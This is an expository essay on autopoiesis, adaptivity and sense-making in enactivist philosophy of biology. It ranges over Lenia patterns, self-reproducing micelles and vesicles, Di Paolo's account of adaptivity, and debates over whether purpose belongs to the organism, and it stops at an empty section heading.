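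Gliders break easily when they run into things, and so do many of the moving patterns that people have found by hand in Lenia. Lenia is a relative of the Game of Life in which each square holds a continuous value instead of being on or off. At each step, the program uses a weighted sum of the values around a square to calculate how much the square's own value should rise or fall. There are endless possible weightings and growth rules, and most produce nothing that stays in one piece.

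Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, automated the search. Their program picks a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached. It starts from rules that have already produced a pattern nearby, runs them for 50 steps and compares the result with a disk centred on the target. It then adjusts the rules and the starting pattern by gradient descent, making many small changes that each reduce the difference.

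The near half of the grid is clear. The far half contains obstacles, which the program places randomly each time, so a pattern must get past them intact to reach a distant target. Obstacles give off no signal, so a pattern can respond to one only after the obstacle has deformed it.

The team made ten runs and kept 160 sets of rules and starting patterns from each, for a total of 1,600. Of these, 486 produced a compact pattern that stayed together and moved, and 261 of the moving patterns survived at least 95% of a set of obstacle tests. A random search with the same budget of 117,000 simulations found 30 moving patterns, 20 of which were about as robust.

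The new method has a much higher yield, but a smaller share of its moving patterns were robust, 54% against two thirds for the random search. Much of its advantage is that it finds moving patterns at all, and faster ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the new method because the 486 include patterns from early in the search, before the team introduced obstacles. Training with obstacles does help, since the patterns were less robust when the team left obstacles out altogether.

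Hamon and colleagues then gave the ten best patterns 45 further tests, each with ten random trials. They changed the number, size and speed of the obstacles, made squares update irregularly, added noise and altered the scale of the pattern. The patterns mostly performed well, although none of these conditions had occurred during the search. In separate trials with several patterns on one grid, the patterns could remain distinct individuals, and some attracted each other or reproduced.

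To survive a test, a pattern had to be a single compact mass at the end. Hamon and colleagues based this measure on Beer's idea of the perturbations that a system can tolerate. Beer also traces which processes produce which, but the survival test does not measure this. The results are good evidence that simple local rules can produce a pattern that holds together when perturbed, but weaker evidence that the pattern produces itself in the sense of the first clause.

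### Micelles, vesicles and synthetic cells

Varela, Maturana and Uribe ended their paper with a suggestion for chemists that nobody had yet tried. They thought a liposome, a tiny hollow ball of fat-like molecules in water, would be autopoietic if its own components reacted to make the molecules of its membrane, and could do so only at the concentrations that the membrane maintains.

Pier Luigi Luisi's group in Zürich took up the idea in the late 1980s, at first with Varela. They began with reverse micelles, which are droplets of water in oil, each coated with surfactant. Surfactants are soap-like molecules with one end that repels water. They intended reactions in the droplets to make more surfactant and so more droplets.

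By 1992 the group had a version that worked in water. Ethyl caprylate, an oily liquid, floats on an alkaline solution, which slowly splits it where the two meet. One product, caprylate, is a surfactant. When there is enough of it, it gathers into ordinary micelles, little balls with the molecules' water-avoiding ends on the inside. The micelles take up more of the oil, which splits much faster there and yields more caprylate, so production speeds up as the micelles multiply.

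The micelles make their only component, the surfactant, from oil and alkali that the experimenter supplies. Von Kamp counted such micelles as autopoietic because the surfactant already in a micelle helps to make more. He admitted that their constant merging, dividing and swapping of molecules poses a difficulty. McMullin had suggested testing for autopoiesis by putting two separately prepared systems together to see whether they remain distinct. Micelles fail this test. Von Kamp replied that the test cannot be decisive, because sperm and eggs would also fail it.

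It seems more serious that nothing in the flask breaks down caprylate. Once formed, a micelle needs no repair and remains when production stops, so it is hardly precarious.

Zepik and colleagues, also in Luisi's group, dealt with this in 2001. They used vesicles of oleate, a surfactant related to olive oil. A vesicle has a double layer of surfactant with water inside, so it looks more like a cell than a micelle does. One reaction made oleate by splitting oleic anhydride at the membrane, and another destroyed oleate by oxidising it. If *S* is the amount of oleate, then

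d*S*/d*t* = *v*(gen) − *v*(dec),

where *v*(gen) is the rate of production and *v*(dec) the rate of destruction. When production was faster, the vesicles grew and multiplied. When destruction was faster, they decayed. When the two rates matched, the vesicles persisted while their material turned over, which the micelles had never done.

Of the early experiments, this experiment comes closest to a thing that lasts by rebuilding itself. But the experimenter supplies both the anhydride and the oxidant, and all the production comes from a single reaction, in which the water inside the vesicle takes no part. Luisi thought these systems were autopoietic but hardly alive. Varela had no objection to calling them alive, and suspected that people's reluctance came from religious ideas about souls.

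Chemists can put more inside a vesicle, but they usually have to supply the added components themselves. In 1995 Luisi's group made vesicles that multiplied while an enzyme copied RNA inside them. The vesicles did not make the enzyme, so each generation had less of it.

More recent groups have tried to get around this in different ways. In 2025 Neal Devaraj's group in San Diego described membranes made of artificial phospholipids. Chemical coupling agents join simpler molecules into these lipids, which later break down. The membrane therefore needs a continuing supply of coupling agent, which makes it precarious in much the same way as a bacterium's proton gradient. The experimenter supplies both the coupling agent and the simpler molecules.

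Juan Pérez-Mercader's group at Harvard uses no biological molecules. In work the group published in 2025, a few synthetic compounds mixed uniformly in water react under green light to form polymers with one water-repelling end. These assemble into vesicles, which grow and release material that forms new vesicles. The experimenter supplies the starting compounds and the light, and the system makes its own membrane material.

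Christophe Danelon's group starts from the machinery of existing cells. They enclose DNA in a vesicle with a purified kit for making proteins. The kit uses the genes to make enzymes, some of which copy the DNA while others build membrane lipids. This is much more of a network than a single reaction. But the ribosomes in the kit come from living *E. coli*, and the vesicle does not replace them. The 1974 cell also depended on a catalyst it did not make, though the vesicle makes a good deal more of its own components.

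The laboratory systems thus tend to meet one clause well and the other poorly. Those that make their whole boundary have very little network inside it, and the one with a real network inherits its most important parts instead of making them.

| System | Regenerates the network that made it (clause 1) | Makes itself a distinct unit (clause 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 cell, with the missing rule | In part: it makes links but never the catalyst | Yes, except while the wall is broken |
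| von Kamp's dividing cells | Yes, in a chemistry designed for the purpose | Yes |
| Glider | Yes, on Beer's interpretation | Yes, on the same interpretation |
| Lenia patterns of Hamon and colleagues | Not established by the survival tests | Yes: they stay compact and separate |
| Caprylate micelles | Barely: one reaction, and nothing to repair | Doubtful, since they merge and swap molecules |
| Oleate vesicles | Barely: one reaction, but with real turnover | Yes |
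| Devaraj's membranes | In part: lipids form and break down, but only with added coupling agent | Yes |
| Pérez-Mercader's vesicles | In part: they make membrane polymers from supplied compounds | Yes |
| Danelon's vesicles | In part: they make enzymes, lipids and DNA, but not ribosomes | In part: they add lipids to a membrane that the experimenter made |

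## How staying alive gives things a meaning for the organism

The oleate vesicles in Zepik's experiment could do nothing to get more oleate when their supply fell short, but a hungry bacterium can swim to where there is more food. Enactivists call this sense-making, the activity by which an organism's surroundings come to matter to it as good, bad or neutral. They have tried to derive sense-making from the fact that a cell produces itself.

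### Environment and world

Varela distinguished between an organism's environment and its world. The environment is what a physicist or chemist could describe without mentioning the organism, and the world is those same surroundings as they matter to the organism's continued existence. His example is a bacterium in a solution of sucrose, or table sugar. A chemist can describe how steeply the concentration rises and how the molecules cross a membrane, but that description doesn't include sucrose being food. In Varela's view, sucrose is food only because a bacterium swims towards more of it and uses it to keep itself going. He called the meaning that the organism adds a "surplus of signification".

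Varela did not name a species in his example, but *E. coli* makes it clearer. Many strains, including the common laboratory strain K-12, cannot use sucrose. In a sucrose solution, K-12 and a strain that can use sucrose share the same environment, but the sucrose is food for only one of them. Being food is therefore a relation between a molecule and a cell. Few people would dispute this, since grass is food for cows but not for cats. Varela made the stronger claim that the relation holds from the cell's own perspective, not only in a biologist's description of it.

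Varela often wrote that organisms "bring forth" their worlds, which worried Thompson because it seemed to imply that an organism creates its world alone. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson recalls rewriting such sentences for *The Embodied Mind* so that the organism and its environment brought forth a world together. The philosopher Donn Welton later raised a similar worry, pointing out that sucrose also acts on the bacterium by drawing it up the gradient. Thompson agreed. Sucrose has to be able to form a gradient and pass through a membrane before it can be food for any organism.

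Thompson divides sense-making into three parts. The organism is open to its surroundings, conditions there count as good or bad by its norms, and it turns towards them or away. Many swimming bacteria can detect about fifty chemicals. While the concentration of a nutrient is rising, the cell keeps swimming in the same direction. When the concentration falls, the cell tumbles at random until it points somewhere better. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson described life as autopoiesis plus cognition. He now prefers to say that all living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. If "cognition" means being directed towards objects, a single cell doesn't have it.

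### From self-production to sense-making

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) tried to show that meaning follows from self-production. They drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who regarded metabolism as the defining feature of life. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism is concerned for its own existence, because it constantly needs new matter. Weber and Varela thought the theory of autopoiesis supplied the biology missing from Jonas's argument.

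Their essay runs the biology and the philosophy together, so the inference is hard to isolate. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo reconstructed it in three steps:

1. Self-production sets a norm. Whatever lets the system go on producing itself is good for it, and whatever stops it is bad.
2. The system evaluates what it encounters by that norm.
3. The system's surroundings therefore have a meaning for it, so it is a sense-maker.

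Weber and Varela write that self-production is "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". An outside event matters to an organism only because of how it affects the organism's survival, and this gives the event a valence, meaning that it attracts or repels. They conclude that life lays "a ubiquitous scale of value" over the world.

Some critics reject the first step. Barrett contrasts Weber and Varela's view with one on which the conditions for staying in existence provide only a proscriptive norm, which rules out whatever would end the system but doesn't recommend anything else. Barrett questions whether precariousness can get us from such a norm to Jonas's concern for existence. This seems a fair question, since a candle flame is always close to going out and nobody thinks it is concerned about its existence. There is also a dispute about whether such norms are real or only ascribed.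 Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo hold that dispositions can explain some of these processes better.

Di Paolo accepted that self-production sets a norm. He objected to the second step.

### Alive until impact

The second step moves from "sucrose is good for this bacterium" to "this bacterium treats sucrose as good". Di Paolo objects that autopoiesis, as Maturana and Varela defined it, is all or nothing. If a weak sugar solution contains enough for a bacterium to live on, the bacterium produces itself both there and in a solution twice as strong. By the standard of self-production alone, the stronger solution is therefore no better. Yet the bacterium swims towards it, which is the behaviour the sucrose example was supposed to explain.

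Dangers present the same difficulty. A person who has fallen off a cliff goes on breathing and making new cells all the way down. If the only standard is whether self-production continues, the fall is viable until impact, and we have no reason to call the last second worse than the first, or to call either bad.

Varela had suggested that meaning comes from breakdowns in self-production, which range from a shortage of some chemical to a hole in the membrane. Each breakdown triggers action on what is missing, and he cited the 1974 computer model, which mends its own wall. But in that model, a link closes the gap only if it happens to drift there after the wall has broken. The simulated cell has no way to register that a gap is bad or that one is about to open. A repair that starts after the breakdown is also useless if the breakdown is fatal, as in a fall from a cliff.

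### Adaptivity

Di Paolo's solution starts from the system's viability set, the range of states within which it can go on producing itself. For a bacterium, the set has limits such as temperature, acidity and stored energy. Bare autopoiesis depends only on whether the system is inside the set. Di Paolo added that an organism must also respond to whether its state is moving toward those limits, a capacity he called adaptivity.

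His definition covers a system that can, in some circumstances, regulate its own states and its relation to its environment. When its state is close enough to the edge of the viability set, two things happen:

1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the edge from tendencies that lead away from it, and acts differently on each.
2. It turns the tendencies towards the edge into tendencies away from it, or at least brings them nearer to that. As a result, it does not arrive at the edge still heading outwards.

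A hypothetical cell starts with 4 units of stored energy, uses 1 unit a minute, and dies when the store reaches 0. Where it is now, it takes in 0.5 units a minute, a net loss of 0.5, so it will die in eight minutes if it stays there. Further up the sugar gradient, it would take in 1.5 units a minute, a net gain of 0.5. An adaptive version of the cell moves up the gradient when its store falls to 2 units. For simplicity, the move takes no time and uses no energy.

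| Minute | Store if the cell stays | Store of the adaptive cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 (it moves) |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0 (it dies) | 4 |

The two cells have identical stores for the first four minutes, and both are autopoietic until the first one dies. They differ because only one can respond to the shortage at minute 4.

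The first clause of the definition requires the adaptive cell to register both that its store is at 2 units and that it is falling. Just after the move, the store is still at 2 but is now rising, so a cell that responded only to the level would leave the good spot as soon as it got there. The second clause describes what the move achieves, which is to turn a loss of 0.5 units a minute into a gain of 0.5.

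A current might carry a third cell up the gradient at minute 4. Its store would follow the same course as the adaptive cell's, but it would have survived by luck. Adaptivity is a capacity, so a record of how the store rose and fell cannot show whether a cell has it. To find out, you would have to change the conditions and see whether the cell's behaviour changed in a way that kept it alive.

### What adaptivity adds

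At minute 6, one cell has two minutes left to live and the other is recovering. A cell that responds to this difference treats one condition as worse than another, so adaptivity provides degrees of better and worse that self-production alone does not.

Taken literally, though, the definition only separates approaching the edge from moving away from it. In the sugar example, if one spot supplies 1.5 units a minute and another supplies 2, the cell's store rises in both, and the definition does not rank them. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, observe that organisms usually do more than avoid the edge, and also actively seek to improve their condition. The richer spot might be better even for a cell in no immediate danger, because a larger store lasts longer in a shortage. Back in the poor spot, a store of 4 lasts eight minutes and a store of 2 lasts only four. A place that fills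 the store faster therefore prepares the cell sooner for a shortage. On this reading, how good a place is depends partly on what might happen later.

Adaptivity also helps us describe illness and stress. Suppose a bacterium has a damaged flagellum, the rotating filament with which it swims. While food is close by, it produces itself as well as its neighbours do, but it can escape fewer kinds of trouble. We can reasonably call that illness, and say that an organism is under stress when its regulation is working near its limit. Barandiaran and Moreno add that an organism can regulate itself badly. A body might hold its temperature steady at 42 °C against every disturbance even though that temperature is harming it. We must therefore judge its regulation by some standard other than the temperature it maintains.

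Learned signs also become possible. The smell of food neither feeds nor harms an animal, so it is neutral by the standard of self-production alone. But an animal that has learned to follow the smell will often do so long before it runs short of energy, and the smell then matters because of the food it leads to. The smell can also mislead, as in a baited trap. The definition allows for such learning but doesn't guarantee it. The invented cell, with its threshold fixed at 2, can't learn because it has no way of changing how it regulates itself in light of the results.

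Adaptivity also gives the organism's activity a direction in time. A system either is or isn't producing itself at any instant, but its store can only rise or fall over time. A swimming bacterium compares the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds earlier. It responds to a change that has already begun, and the response is useful because it prevents a later state, which the cell doesn't need to represent.

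### How close is close enough?

Di Paolo's definition applies when a system is "sufficiently close" to the edge, but he doesn't specify how close that is. Suppose the invented cell takes in only 0.5 units a minute on its way to the richer spot. If it sets off with 2 units, it will survive a three-minute swim but not a five-minute one. So what counts as close enough depends on how fast the cell swims and how far it is from the richer spot.

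Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, wanted a model in which these distances could be measured. They also wanted the limits of viability to come from the system's own chemistry. Earlier modellers had mostly drawn the limits themselves, much as the rule about reaching 0 does for the invented cell. Barandiaran and Egbert reduced metabolism to two quantities: *F*, the concentration of food, and *A*, the concentration of all the chemicals that turn food into more of themselves. With the values they chose for the reaction rates, *A* changes according to

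d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*.

The first term is the production of new *A* from food, which speeds up sharply when there is more *A* to drive it. The second is the same reaction running backwards, and the third is decay.

If *F* stays at 1.4, *A* can remain steady at 0, at about 1.76 or at about 7.57. If *A* starts above 1.76, it rises or falls to 7.57, but if it starts below 1.76, it falls to 0 because production can't keep up with decay. The reactions therefore set a limit of viability at about 1.76. If *F* stays below about 1.1, the system dies however much *A* it starts with.

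Barandiaran and Egbert call a state viable if the system would survive if its surroundings stayed the same, and precarious if the system is alive but will die unless the food supply improves. With *F* at 1.0 and *A* at 5, for instance, the system is losing *A* but would recover if *F* rose to 1.4 soon enough. Below the precarious states are terminal ones, in which the system will die however much food is supplied, because food can get through a membrane only so fast. Di Paolo uses "precarious" more broadly, for every process in a living cell, even when the cell has plenty of food.

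For each precarious state, they calculated the smallest steady increase in *F* that would bring the system back to safety in time. They call the resulting map the normative field. It gives Di Paolo's norm a size as well as a direction, since a system close to death needs a much faster increase than one that has only started to decline. In viable states the field is zero, because the system doesn't have to do anything. By this measure, a well-fed bacterium that swims to a richer spot is not following a norm, so Varela's example is still only partly explained.

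Barandiaran and Egbert also gave the model cell a way of swimming based on that of *E. coli*, with some random error, and released three cells at different distances from a peak of food. One swam the wrong way twice and survived. Another strayed slightly and then headed the right way, but ran out of *A* before it could reach enough food. By their definition, this cell was following the norm when it died, because its swimming was improving its food supply, though too slowly. The model can therefore be used to distinguish a wrong move from a right move that fails, which would be impossible if we knew only whether the cell was alive or dead.

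They point out a weakness that also affects the sucrose example. Their cell responds to changes in *F* but cannot register *A*, so it swims the same way whether it is starving or full. It does well because more food is always good in the model. In their words, a system can follow a norm "yet do so blindly". Real *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, which suggests it can be blind in the same way. The invented cell avoids this problem because it responds to its own store.

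Barandiaran and Egbert suggest making the swimming depend on *A* as well. Many species of bacteria do adjust their swimming to their metabolic state, and for these it is easier to say that the cell evaluates its surroundings by its own needs. A bacterium that follows only an outside signal satisfies Di Paolo's first clause only if responding to an indirect sign of a tendency counts as distinguishing that tendency. Perhaps it should, since no organism can measure its own viability directly. But then the sign's usual reliability needs another explanation, presumably natural selection.

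### A partly separate regulator

Something in the invented cell must respond to the falling store and start the swimming. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that this mechanism has to be partly separate from the metabolism it serves.

A cell that has no such mechanism makes their argument easier to follow. Suppose it spends a quarter of its store each minute. With 4 units it spends 1 a minute, as before. Its spending falls as the store shrinks, and at 2 units it spends 0.5 a minute, which is what it takes in. The store levels off at 2 and the cell survives without moving. Barandiaran and Moreno would call this structural stability, because the network as a whole absorbs the change and you cannot single out one part that regulates another.

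They think that structural stability is enough for simple systems in steady surroundings, but that complex, fragile systems in changing surroundings need to switch between different ways of sustaining themselves. To do so, a system must detect a tendency and correct it through a process distinct from the one that has the tendency. A partly separate regulator can vary without disrupting the basic chemistry and still act on it when needed.

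They give three examples from bacteria:

- *Buchnera aphidicola* lives inside insects that provide it with steady conditions and nearly everything it needs. Its regulatory mechanisms have degenerated. Barandiaran and Moreno count it as alive, but not as an adaptive agent.
- *E. coli* normally lives on glucose. When glucose is scarce and lactose is present, it switches on genes for using lactose. These genes take no part in metabolism until then, so the cell can use them as a switch. This is adaptive, but the changes are mainly internal, and on their account agency requires more than that.
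- *E. coli* also swims towards food. A chain of signalling proteins, separate from the reactions that build the cell, connects its receptors to its flagella.

These examples show that bacteria often have separate regulators, but it is less clear that adaptivity always requires one. *E. coli* makes the amino acid isoleucine in several steps, and isoleucine switches off the enzyme for the first step by binding to a special site on it. That enzyme is an ordinary part of metabolism, but it also responds to the amount of isoleucine. The separation here is between two sites on one molecule, which is hardly a subsystem. Barandiaran and Moreno's argument supports a distinct sensing process, but this process may be very small. It also mustn't be too separate, or it will have the same problem as the model cell that cannot register its own *A*.

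### Does adaptivity follow from autopoiesis?

Maturana and Varela thought that autopoiesis was enough to make something alive. Thompson now thinks that a living thing must also be adaptive. He cites artificial vesicles that make and mend their own boundaries but cannot adjust to their surroundings as bacteria do. This evidence is not decisive, because the vesicles contain so little chemistry that they may not be autopoietic. *Buchnera* has a real metabolism, so it is a better example of autopoiesis without adaptivity. But Barandiaran and Moreno say that all present-day organisms are adaptive, so they presumably think that *Buchnera* retains some slight capacity to regulate itself.

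The example of the cell that uses up a quarter of its store each minute supports the same point without relying on either case. The definition of autopoiesis allows such a cell to produce all its own parts and its boundary, even though it cannot detect whether its store is falling or rising. If that description is coherent, adaptivity does not follow from autopoiesis. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, come close to saying so when they describe such developments as extensions of the original theory, "perhaps even departures" from it.

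Barandiaran and Moreno find it hard to imagine how a regulator could come to suit a cell's needs without natural selection. If they are right, a cell's present organisation may determine what is good for it, but its ability to pursue that good also depends on its ancestry. Weber and Varela's argument, which relies on self-production alone, would then need to include evolution too.

Thompson sometimes uses "autopoiesis" in a broad sense that includes adaptivity. This makes it much easier to get from self-production to sense-making, but only because the definition contains most of what the argument was meant to establish. If being alive also requires adaptivity, then either *Buchnera* still regulates itself a little or it isn't alive.

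## Whether purpose belongs to the organism or to the observer

A biologist who watches a bacterium swim towards sugar may say that it is trying to reach food. If "trying" is only the biologist's description, the bacterium has no standard of its own by which sugar is good. Maturana and Varela originally took roughly that view, and Varela later gave it up.

### The theory without purposes

Biologists often say what things are for, and in the mid-twentieth century many wanted to keep doing so without implying that nature has aims. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces several attempts to do this. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, whose work helped found cybernetics, explained purposeful behaviour by negative feedback, in which a machine corrects its own departures from a target. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed replacing "teleology", the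 traditional name for explanation by purposes, with "teleonomy". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr then defined a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", by which he meant a genetic program.

Maturana and Varela rejected both teleology and its replacement, teleonomy. *Dispensability of Teleonomy* (1980), a chapter of their first book, calls these notions "unnecessary for the understanding of the living organization". The book's introduction objects that purpose and function are "intrinsically referential", meaning that they relate a thing to something beyond it, as when a biologist says that an enzyme is there for the sake of the cell's growth. The same reactions happen in the same order whether or not the biologist describes them this way.

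This is a good reason to leave purpose out of the definition of life, but a weaker reason to think that living things have no purposes. Similarly, the water in a kettle can be hot even though a list of how every molecule is moving doesn't include its temperature.

### Kant's natural purposes

Weber and Varela drew on Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) for their new view. Kant rejected the idea that rivers exist so that people can sail on them. He thought organisms were different, and called a thing a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". Its parts must exist for the sake of one another and must also produce one another. The wheels of a watch meet only the first condition, because a watchmaker made them all. A tree, by contrast, grows its own leaves, which in turn feed the tree.

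Weber and Varela say that Kant anticipated the definition of autopoiesis almost word for word. But Kant thought that human minds cannot understand a living thing, such as a tree, through mechanical causes alone. He concluded that we have to judge it as if something had made it on purpose, without knowing whether anything did, and not that it really has purposes. He expected that no future Newton would explain even a blade of grass without the idea of purpose.

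Weber and Varela found this position unstable and wanted to replace "as if" with a real purpose in the organism. They believe that the modern science of self-organisation has given the causal explanation Kant thought impossible. That seems right about how a cell's parts produce one another, but it helps their case less than they suggest. Kant brought in purposes because he thought mechanical explanation was insufficient. If enzymes and membranes explain this mutual production, his reason for invoking purpose no longer applies, and Maturana and Varela had drawn that conclusion from the same biology thirty years earlier. The biology alone cannot justify Varela's change of mind, so the argument depends heavily on what he and Weber took from Hans Jonas.

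### Jonas and the evidence of being alive

Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher, studied with Martin Heidegger. Heidegger held that human beings are concerned about their own existence, and Jonas extended the idea to all living things. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct Jonas's argument from several works, including an early book that publishers rejected and that came out only in 2016.

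Jonas begins with the fact that scientists do not look for purposes in nature, an exclusion he calls "an a priori prohibition of modern science". Because this is a rule about what counts as an explanation, the success of science under it does not show that purposes don't exist. We can hardly deny them in our own case, since even a philosopher who argues that nobody has purposes has the purpose of convincing the reader.

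Jonas finds it implausible that purpose appeared only with human beings, since we evolved from other organisms. He also looks for it in metabolism. A stone stays the same stone by keeping its matter, whereas an organism has to keep exchanging its matter and dies if it stops. Jonas interprets this constant activity as concern for continuing to exist. He writes that "life can be known only by life". He thinks we can recognise this concern because we are organisms ourselves and know from the inside what it is to need something.

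Jonas supports this with a thought experiment about a god who is a perfect mathematician and knows the world only as matter spread out in space. According to Jonas, this god could follow every particle through a lizard and know the chemistry of sight without recognizing that the lizard is an individual with a life of its own or understanding what seeing is.

The evidence here is each person's experience of their own purposes, extended to other organisms because they resemble us. It is good evidence about human beings. But the charge of self-contradiction applies only to people who deny human purposes, not to someone who thinks that purposes need a brain. Our evolution from simpler organisms doesn't show that they had purposes either. Eyes evolved gradually in the descendants of creatures that had none, and nobody infers that the first cells had some slight ability to see. If purpose requires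 a complicated arrangement of parts, it could have evolved in the same way.

Critics such as the philosopher Renaud Barbaras say that Jonas finds an inner life in himself and projects it onto metabolism. Hverven and Netland think Jonas's best material avoids this because it starts from encounters with other creatures. If we wonder whether a lizard by the roadside is alive, we can tickle it with a stalk of grass and see whether it moves. With a newly planted sapling, we wait some days to see whether it grows. On their reading, we recognise life in others before we inspect our own minds, so we are not projecting anything.

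This is more plausible as a description of how people come to know living things. But the grass stalk tests whether the lizard is alive, and whether everything alive has purposes is the point in dispute. People also see chasing and fleeing in a cartoon of moving triangles, so a strong impression of purpose does not show that the purpose is real. Hverven and Netland admit that a few pages later Jonas says we observe only the lizard's motions and know about sensing "from within", in ourselves, which sounds very much like the projection they want to clear him of.

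### Can a science of mind use this evidence?

In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016), Villalobos and Ward object to enactivists' use of Jonas. They regard inferring a bacterium's concern from our own as anthropomorphism, and they say that scientific enquiry rules out unexplained purposes in nature. Since enactivists want to found a new kind of cognitive science, they must either give up Jonas's inference or describe another conception of science that allows it.

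Hverven and Netland answer that Villalobos and Ward have mistaken a rule of method for a fact about the world. This is not quite fair, since Villalobos and Ward call the prohibition a methodological assumption, and a rule of method is all they need if the question is what may go into a science. Hverven and Netland also say that Jonas wanted people to allow for a pre-scientific kind of knowledge alongside science, not to put purposes into scientific theories. This may answer the objection to Jonas, but enactivists still face the choice that Villalobos and Ward gave them.

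Several philosophers published replies alongside the 2016 article. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward's own position, which they take from Maturana, is open to the same accusation. If so, both sides still have the problem. *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016) concludes that neither side's inference solves the problem. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* is more useful to enactivists. It points out that they also try to justify their talk of purpose scientifically, and a purpose that science can explain would not break the rule.

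The usual way to argue that purpose belongs to the organism is to derive it from how the organism is organised. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes a version based on closure of constraints, in which the parts that channel a cell's processes also maintain one another. This version recognises more than one kind of causation, so that mechanism and purpose can belong to a single causal network. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) think that Hegel, who took organisms to be purposive in their own right, is a good philosophical model for enactivists who take this approach. The approach doesn't rely on anyone's own experience of being alive, but it works only if organisation can give a system a purpose.

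### Circles, arrows and candle flames

Villalobos and Ward had already questioned this in 2015. Thompson contrasts living things, which determine their own behaviour, with a bank machine, whose designers determine what it does. Villalobos and Ward reply that structural determinism holds for every physical system, and that Maturana himself illustrated it with a tape recorder. So self-determination in this sense does not distinguish a bacterium from a tape recorder.

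Villalobos and Ward then turn to closure. How a bacterium moves affects what it senses, and what it senses affects how it moves. Thompson quotes the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that it is impossible to say which side of such an exchange started first. Villalobos and Ward agree, but they use the point against Thompson. A circle, unlike an arrow, has no beginning, end or target. If sensing and moving form a circle that runs through the surrounding water, they argue, nothing about the circle directs it at the part with the sugar in it. We single out that part because it is where we stand when we watch the organism. Maturana went further and wrote that for a living system operating as a closed system "there is no inside or outside".

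Maturana's claim holds at most for the loop of sensing and moving. The bacterium's network of production has an inside and an outside, because the bacterium makes its enzymes but not the sugar. This doesn't show that the bacterium is directed at what is outside it, so the argument about the circle still needs an answer.

The argument succeeds against anyone who tries to get purpose out of the bare fact that a loop closes. However, Villalobos and Ward draw the much stronger conclusion that direction cannot come from the system's "structural dynamics" at all. A heating system is also a loop with no first step. The room's temperature affects the thermostat, the thermostat controls the boiler, and the boiler warms the room. Yet if you open a window for a minute, or start with the house freezing, the temperature comes back to the same range. The system has a direction in the sense that it tends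 towards one condition from many starting points, whether or not anybody is watching.

Adaptivity gives an organism the same sort of direction, but Villalobos and Ward expressly leave adaptivity aside. The invented cell that moves when its energy store falls to 2 units turns a decline into a recovery. If you gave it a larger starting store or put it in a different poor spot, it would still move away from death if it could. So a loop can have a direction without being directed at one of its own parts. But this direction is towards staying alive, and saying that the cell is directed at sugar takes a further argument. One could argue that it is, because its receptors respond to sugar and sugar makes the response useful. That argument works less well for *E. coli* swimming towards a chemical it can't use.

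Villalobos and Ward's other argument is that interacting selectively with the surroundings is not enough for purpose. A candle flame needs oxygen, or another gas that supports burning, while nitrogen and argon do nothing to sustain it. The flame interacts selectively, and what it interacts with keeps it going, but nobody says that it seeks or values oxygen. Similarly, the water in a mug takes up material from tea leaves but not from the tea bag, and the fabric of a chair responds to the sitter's weight but not to the colour of his hair. Villalobos and Ward allow that selective interaction and closure might be enough together, but they ask why combining them should produce purpose when neither does so alone.

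Adaptivity excludes the ordinary candle. A flame in stale air dims and goes out, and nothing in it responds to the falling oxygen by drawing in more. Hverven and Netland also make this point, citing Di Paolo and his colleagues, who find no sign so far that flames or tornadoes regulate themselves adaptively. But someone could build a lamp with a metal strip that bends as the flame cools and opens an air vent. This lamp would respond to its own decline and reverse it, but it still seems wrong to say that it wants to stay lit.

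An enactivist can answer that the flame did not make the strip, which would last for years in a drawer. A bacterium builds its own receptors and flagella, which would decay if its metabolism stopped. The reply to the candle therefore needs adaptivity, self-production and precariousness together. This reply also suggests an answer to the question about combinations. The lamp's owner decides that it should stay lit, whereas a bacterium has to avoid certain conditions because of what it is, regardless of what anyone wants from it. This is a decent reason to say that the standard belongs to the bacterium, but not yet a reason to say the bacterium cares about it.

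### Norms that only forbid

Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that even if the standard belongs to the organism, it is too weak for what enactivists want to do with it. A purely proscriptive norm gives an organism no reason to prefer one survivable state to another.

*The Embodied Mind* took this view deliberately, because it opposed the idea that evolution finds the best solution to a problem set in advance. Weber and Varela wrote about life affirming itself, which sounds more positive. Barrett finds it hard to tell whether they had moved beyond the older view.

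Barrett doesn't think adaptivity helps much. An adaptive system acts to move away from conditions that threaten its survival, and if it ends up better organised than before, that is luck. He calls this "proscriptive normativity plus fortuitous change". This account seems to leave out much of what animals do. When a well-fed kitten chases a piece of string, it is in no danger, so by this standard nothing about the game is good or bad for it.

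Kittens probably play because it prepares them to hunt, much as a larger energy store prepares a cell for a shortage. But a game that taught a kitten nothing would still seem to be good for it if the kitten enjoyed it. Di Paolo and his colleagues have also proposed that one organism can contain several self-maintaining systems, each with its own norms. Barrett agrees that this makes the account richer. But each system's norms still concern only its own persistence, so adding systems only gives the animal more things to avoid.

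The objection matters less for bacteria, for which avoiding death may be most of what there is to do, but it is serious for any attempt to explain human values in the same terms. Enactivists cannot easily add goals beyond the organism's own persistence. Such goals would have to come from somewhere else, and Barrett sees a conflict between them and the enactive idea of autonomy.

### Mistakes without anyone to correct them

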